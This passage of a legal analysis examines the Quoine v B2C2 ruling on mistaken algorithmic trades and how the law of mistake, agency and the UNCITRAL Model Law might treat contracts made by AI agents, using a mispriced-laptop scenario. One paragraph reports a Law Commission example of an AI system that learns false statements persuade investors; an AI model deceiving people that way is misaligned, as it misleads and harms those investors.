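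In *Making Mistakes with Machines*, Dhanoa (2021) thinks the courts reached the right result but should not have looked only at the programmer. Dhanoa compares the relationship to that of a client and a lawyer, and would focus on the party who chose and used the program. Under that approach, a firm could not avoid the consequences of its own knowledge by having someone else write the code.

### Who took the risk of a breakdown

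The majority answered most of these criticisms by saying that the parties had chosen to trade by program without a right to review the results. Mance replied that using a program carries risks, but not the risk of being bound by a contract that anyone would recognise as the product of a breakdown. Low and Mik likewise argue that traders who give up the right to know about each contract still have the protection of the law of mistake.

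The decision to automate does not show which risks a trader accepted, so neither side can settle the question by pointing to that decision. Dhanoa would have courts decide first, as a separate step, whether the party asking for relief had taken on the risk of the mistake, and only then consider what anyone knew. The step comes from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American contract law.

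Quoine could easily have protected itself in its terms, and did so five months later. Mance accepted that better terms would have solved the problem, but said this was also true of many situations in which judges already give relief, such as misrepresentation and duress. Fu notes that the users of an exchange usually have to accept its standard terms. The drafting argument is therefore much stronger against Quoine than against its borrowers, and it was unclear which of them would bear the loss in the end.

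Quoine's carelessness counts against it more heavily. Menon said that carelessness is relevant in equity but does not alone rule out relief. Mance agreed that a court should weigh it, but pointed out that mistakes usually involve some fault. He did not think Quoine's errors were bad enough to justify a loss of perhaps millions of dollars and an equal windfall for B2C2. But Quoine was best placed to prevent the trades, and an exchange that can cancel trades afterwards has less reason to install price limits and working alarms.

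Mance admitted that his approach would reduce certainty somewhat. He quoted the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield, who had called certainty the great object in commercial dealings but had also said that courts should above all do substantial justice. The reasonable trader test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate, but harder to apply to the prices of 0.05 to 1 Bitcoin that Pulsar paid other traders that night. A reasonable trader might attribute the lower figure to a thin market and the higher one to a breakdown, but the test sets no threshold between them.

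The programmer test does not make outcomes very certain either. It made the result depend on why one programmer had changed a number in 2016, which nobody on the other side of the trades could have known. A trader can at least compare a price with those on other exchanges.

The dissent is weak on B2C2's resale of roughly 1,000 Bitcoin, almost a third of the total. Mance said that cancelling the trades harmed neither B2C2 nor anyone else, but he relied on nobody having argued otherwise. No court examined the resale prices. B2C2 had been paid for the Bitcoin it resold, so returning the whole amount would not necessarily have caused it a loss, but it would have lost money if the price had risen before it could buy replacements.

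Fu suggests that courts could award compensation for losses of this kind. German law provides it when a mistaken party cancels a contract, unless the other party knew or ought to have known of the grounds for cancelling. To apply that exception in a case like this one, a court would again have to decide whose knowledge counts and when.

### The tests on different facts

If Boonen had learned of Quoine's fault an hour before the trades, realised that the order book was running out, and left his program on to profit, he would have had the knowledge and purpose that Menon's test requires. Quoine could still have lost, because on the majority's view only equity could have helped with this kind of mistake, and they did not decide whether it would. If Boonen had noticed the fault but not thought about his deep price, Quoine would probably have failed on knowledge as well. In Mance's view, the sales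 were voidable anyway, and Boonen's silence would only have strengthened the case for relief.

Mance raised the possibility that a mechanical digger had cut the cable between the exchange and the Quoter Program. Under the programmer test, B2C2 would still keep the Bitcoin, even if Quoine had done nothing wrong, because the cause of the fault has no bearing on what Boonen knew. Mance thought justice clearly required relief in such a case. But the cut cable would excuse Quoine only for the lost connection. Quoine would still have switched off the alert and run an exchange without price limits, and a court weighing fault would have to take that into account.

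The last variation, in which B2C2's program resells all the Bitcoin before anyone notices, is the hardest for Mance. The programmer test would still give the same answer, since it depends on what the programmer knew before the sale to B2C2. To protect the later buyers, a court following Mance's approach could refuse to set that sale aside. B2C2 would then keep its windfall merely because its program had worked quickly. A court could try to avoid this by leaving the buyers alone and making B2C2 hand over what they had paid. The number plate case gives some support for that, because Mance said there that someone who keeps such a benefit, or gives it away, should pay for its value. But he was describing a person who had chosen not to return it, and B2C2's program would have sold the Bitcoin before anyone could ask for it back.

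## What the ruling means for contracts made by AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, such as making a purchase, without anyone approving each step. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to book a holiday. The agent might negotiate a room price with the hotel's agent, with little or no human involvement. If either agent agreed to an absurd price, a court would face the same problem as in *Quoine*, but the software would work very differently from Boonen's.

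### What the courts left open

Thorley expected the law on whose knowledge counts to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". He compared B2C2's program instead to a robot assembling a car, which does what it is programmed to do without knowing why. He thought a trial judge should develop the law only as far as the facts required, so he declined to define the legal relationship between computers and the people who control them.

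He did quote a remark about robots from *Warner-Lambert*, a 2018 patent case in the UK Supreme Court. Lord Briggs imagined a manufacturer with a factory staffed entirely by robots, and a patent that covers a process only when someone uses it for a particular purpose. A court would still have to identify the manufacturer's purpose. Lord Briggs said judges already know how to find the governing mind of a corporation, and he was confident that they could "do the same for robots". But a corporation's governing mind is one or more people, whom a court can question. The passage leaves open whether the mind behind a robot is its maker, its owner or the robot itself.

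The appeal majority were also cautious. Menon said the court should apply the existing law of mistake with small adjustments. He thought legislation might be more suitable if the law needed a fundamental redesign, but he did not think it needed one yet. He also framed the programmer test as a rule for deterministic algorithms, so a later Singapore court could decline to apply it to an AI agent without contradicting him. Lord Mance, by contrast, said the law of mistake had to adapt to artificial intelligence as well as to algorithms.

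### Why the programmer test is hard to apply

The programmer test depends on finding a person who chose what the program did. Boonen chose the deep price, and Quoine's lawyers could cross-examine him about it.

For a learned model, there may be no such person. The Law Commission explains that in older, rule-based systems, developers supply the rules. A machine-learning model develops its behaviour by processing data, and even its developers struggle to know why it produced a given output. In the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), makes a related distinction between AI systems, which can pursue an objective someone has set, and simpler systems, which only carry out set actions.

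The developer knows how it trained the model, the business that built a shopping service on it knows what instructions and further training it added, and the user knows what they asked for. But none of them chose how the agent would respond to a particular offer, so their combined knowledge would not provide the kind of explanation that Boonen gave.

Learned models differ from B2C2's program in more than predictability. B2C2's program was repeatable and followed rules that a person had written, but a program can be repeatable without following such rules. A developer can remove the deliberate randomness from a language model by making it always choose the most likely next word. In principle, the model will then repeat its answers exactly, even though nobody has written a rule for what it should do about a laptop listed at a suspiciously low price.

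The programmer test can also work well for a program that is not deterministic. If a programmer writes down two prices and has the program pick one at random, the programmer still chose both prices and can explain them. A court should therefore ask whether a person chose the rule behind the output, not just whether the output is repeatable.

The test can still catch a person who intends to exploit mistakes. If a user tells an agent to look for pricing errors and place orders before shops correct them, the user has both the knowledge and the purpose that the majority required, even if nobody can explain how the model found a particular error.

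The majority's reference to "the person running the algorithm" helps a little more. For an AI agent, that could be the user or the business that provides the service. UNCITRAL faces a similar question about who "uses" an automated system, and its guide lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. A Singapore court could borrow these factors to decide between the user and the provider.

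However, identifying the right person does not show that they knew anything. Most people who use an AI agent do so to avoid watching it. Menon's phrase covers a user who ignores a warning, but not one who is asleep.

A court might try to fill that gap with constructive knowledge, reasoning that users ought to know that shops sometimes make pricing errors and that an agent looking for the lowest price is likely to find them. But that reasoning would give almost every user constructive knowledge of almost every error. It also would not prove that the user meant to take advantage of an error, which the majority's test requires.

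### Tool or legal agent

One response is to treat an AI agent as a tool, so that its actions bind whoever uses it. UNCITRAL takes this view, describing automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. An Ohio statute, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, partly supports it by allowing programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or what terms they had agreed. This protects the other party, because a purchase by a program might otherwise bind nobody.

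The tool view makes the user responsible for the agent's actions but does not treat the user as knowing what the agent has found out. The Law Commission says that where the law requires knowledge, the relevant person must have it, and it is not enough that the AI system did. Low and Mik had raised this concern even about ordinary programs, arguing in a passage Menon quotes that if only the parties' own awareness counted, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake. The programmer test avoids that immunity by looking at what the programmer knew, but it cannot do so when no programmer chose the output.

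The Law Commission describes a comparable gap in criminal law. In its example, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements persuade more of them to invest. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is an offence, but nobody at the company knew of any particular statement, and the risk may have seemed remote, so possibly nobody is guilty. The Law Commission adds that this gap is not necessarily a fault in the law, since plenty of harm already leads to no liability. One could argue the same about pricing errors and let shops bear the losses from their own mistakes.

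Another response is to treat the software as a legal agent, meaning someone with authority to make contracts for another person, the principal. Quoine argued for this at the trial, relying on a 2017 article by L. H. Scholz and a 2009 article by S. Chopra and Laurence White. The idea is attractive for AI agents because the law often treats what a human agent learns while doing the job as known to the principal. Quoine instead used it to argue that the court should look at what the programmer knew when writing the software, and Thorley agreed. Quoine lost under that test, and Thorley never decided whether a program could be a legal agent.

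The agency view has two serious difficulties. The law does not recognise an AI system as a person, so a court would have to extend the rule about an agent's knowledge to something that cannot be a party to anything. The court would also have to decide what it means for a model to know a fact. The Law Commission raises the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but calls this potentially radical, makes no proposal and doubts that current systems are advanced enough.

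The other difficulty is Scholz's argument, quoted in *Agentic commerce* by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. On that view, someone who told an agent to "restock the office" might not be bound by what it bought. Users could then escape bad bargains because their own instructions were vague, and sellers would have good reason to refuse to deal with agents. Gilbert + Tobin sees little difficulty in finding an intention to contract behind deterministic algorithms, but asks whether the same intention can be found when an AI sets terms by its own judgement.

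Lord Mance's reasonable trader test avoids both debates, because a court need not find knowledge in the software or its programmer. But he was writing about a trade that anyone would recognise as the result of a malfunction, and an AI agent can make a bad bargain while working normally. If the hotel's agent persuades the traveller's agent to pay 40% more than the usual rate, an informed observer might see only poor negotiation. The test would undo contracts made at absurd prices but leave most bad bargains in place, as the law of mistake does for contracts between people.

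### Legislation and model rules

In 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, the Law Commission advised the government on smart legal contracts, which are agreements that a computer program carries out at least partly by itself. Castle (2022), in *Smart contracts*, a barrister's summary of the advice, uses the facts of *Quoine* as an example of two programs making a contract. He reports that the Law Commission found the common law ready for such contracts, or at least flexible enough.

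The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts* (2021) also recommends interpreting contract terms written in code by asking what they would mean to a "reasonable coder", a person who understands code. Like Lord Mance's test, this standard is objective, but it concerns the meaning of a term rather than knowledge of a mistake. A reasonable coder could have found the figure of 10 Bitcoin in Boonen's program. The standard would be little use for a learned model, because a coder could not discover what the model would pay for a laptop by reading its millions or billions of numerical settings.

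UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has legal force only where a country enacts it, and it covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. Article 7 leaves the consequences of attribution to other law, including the law of mistake.

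The drafters considered adding a rule about state of mind. One suggestion, close to Menon's approach, was to allow a person's state of mind to be inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. They dropped the idea because legal requirements and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges. A country that enacts Article 7 will still have to decide whose knowledge counts.

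Article 8, which is optional, deals with unexpected actions. It prevents a party from relying on something the other side's system did if two conditions are met:

- The other side could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The party relying on it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other side did not expect it.

Quoine would have had a better chance under Article 8, because constructive knowledge is enough and the article requires neither unconscionable conduct nor a mistake about a term. But it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so B2C2 could have pointed to the exchange's term that filled orders were irreversible.

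The second condition would also have revived the disagreement between Menon and Lord Mance. According to the guide, a court should consider a reasonable person "in the same situation" as the party relying on the action. B2C2's founders were off duty when the trades took place, so a reasonable person in their situation would have known nothing about them, but one looking at the trades would have known immediately that something was wrong. The guide does not specify how much the reasonable person is supposed to have seen.

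Businesses can also settle these matters in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. Such terms suit companies that trade regularly or share a platform, but a shopper's agent that visits an unfamiliar website will usually find only the shop's standard terms.

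### A laptop for $18

Suppose a fault in a shop's pricing software lists a $1,800 laptop at $18. A buyer has told an AI agent to order 50 laptops as cheaply as possible. Overnight, the agent orders them for $900 instead of $90,000, and the shop's system accepts the order. In the morning, the buyer reads the note "likely pricing error" in the agent's log and demands delivery.

This case is closer to the printer case, *Digilandmall*, than to *Quoine*. The shop stated a price, so its mistake is about a term of the contract and the common law rule can apply. If a person had written that note and then placed the order, the shop would almost certainly win, because a court can find actual knowledge if the buyer was probably aware of the error. The dispute is whether the log counts as the buyer's knowledge.

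Under the programmer test, the model's warning does not count as knowledge of the mistake, so the shop would have to deliver the laptops. The developer, the business behind the agent and the buyer could each say that they had never thought about mispriced laptops. The note shows that the model produced a warning, but not that any of them saw it before the contract was made. The buyer read it only afterwards, which was too late, as it was for Boonen's email about a database breakdown.

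The result would be different if the agent had sent the warning to the buyer's phone and the buyer had read it but let the order go ahead. A buyer who had turned off such warnings to avoid learning of errors would be a harder case. Deliberate blindness counts as actual knowledge, but the court in *Digilandmall* required a "real reason to suppose the existence of a mistake", a phrase it took from a 1996 judgment by Mance himself. Knowing that shops sometimes make errors would probably not be enough.

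On the tool view, a log the buyer hasn't read does not give the buyer actual knowledge of the error. The shop could argue that the buyer had constructive knowledge, because a reasonable buyer would have set the agent to stop and ask when it found a likely error. But the shop would then have to rely on equity, which also requires unconscionable conduct. Lord Mance's reasoning suggests that demanding delivery after reading the log would be enough, but the shop would have to persuade the court of this.

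The shop's best argument at common law is that the AI agent is the buyer's legal agent. If the agent's information counts as the buyer's, the buyer knew of the error and the contract is void. This would give buyers a reason to prefer agents that do not record possible errors. Treating the agent as a tool has a similar drawback, because buyers would benefit from not reading the log until the order has gone through.

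Under Lord Mance's approach, the log would hardly matter. Any reasonable buyer would recognise 1% of the usual price as an error, so a court could set the sale aside. If the price were $1,200, the answer would be less obvious, because the shop might be holding a sale. The log would then be useful evidence of how the offer looked to an informed buyer, even if it didn't prove what this buyer knew.

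The Model Law attributes the order to the buyer and the acceptance to the shop, but Article 7 does not settle whether the buyer knew what was in the log. In a country that had enacted Article 8, the shop could argue that it had no reason to expect a sale at $18 and that the buyer ought to have realised this. It would have a good case if the court assumed that a reasonable buyer would have seen the price or the log. If an employee had typed the wrong price, Article 8 might not apply, because the guide excludes input errors by people interacting with an automated system.

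### Other countries and other claims

The ruling binds only Singapore's courts. An English judge could adopt the programmer test but would find it harder to follow Lord Mance. Menon reads the English authorities as suggesting, on balance, that equity gives no relief for unilateral mistake. The High Court of Australia treated such relief as equitable in *Taylor v Johnson* (1983). English and Australian courts could therefore reach different results on the laptops even if they agreed about what the log proved.

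*Quoine* also concerns only whether a contract stands. Someone who wants compensation for harm done by an AI agent needs a different claim, often in negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes that approach in a draft statement on how English law applies to harm caused by AI, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement*. A negligence claim depends mainly on whether someone owed the injured person a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm, so it can succeed even if nobody knew that anything was wrong. A buyer whose agent ordered 50 unwanted laptops at full price might be bound by the purchase but still have a claim against the business that supplied the agent. The UNCITRAL Model Law leaves such claims to other law.
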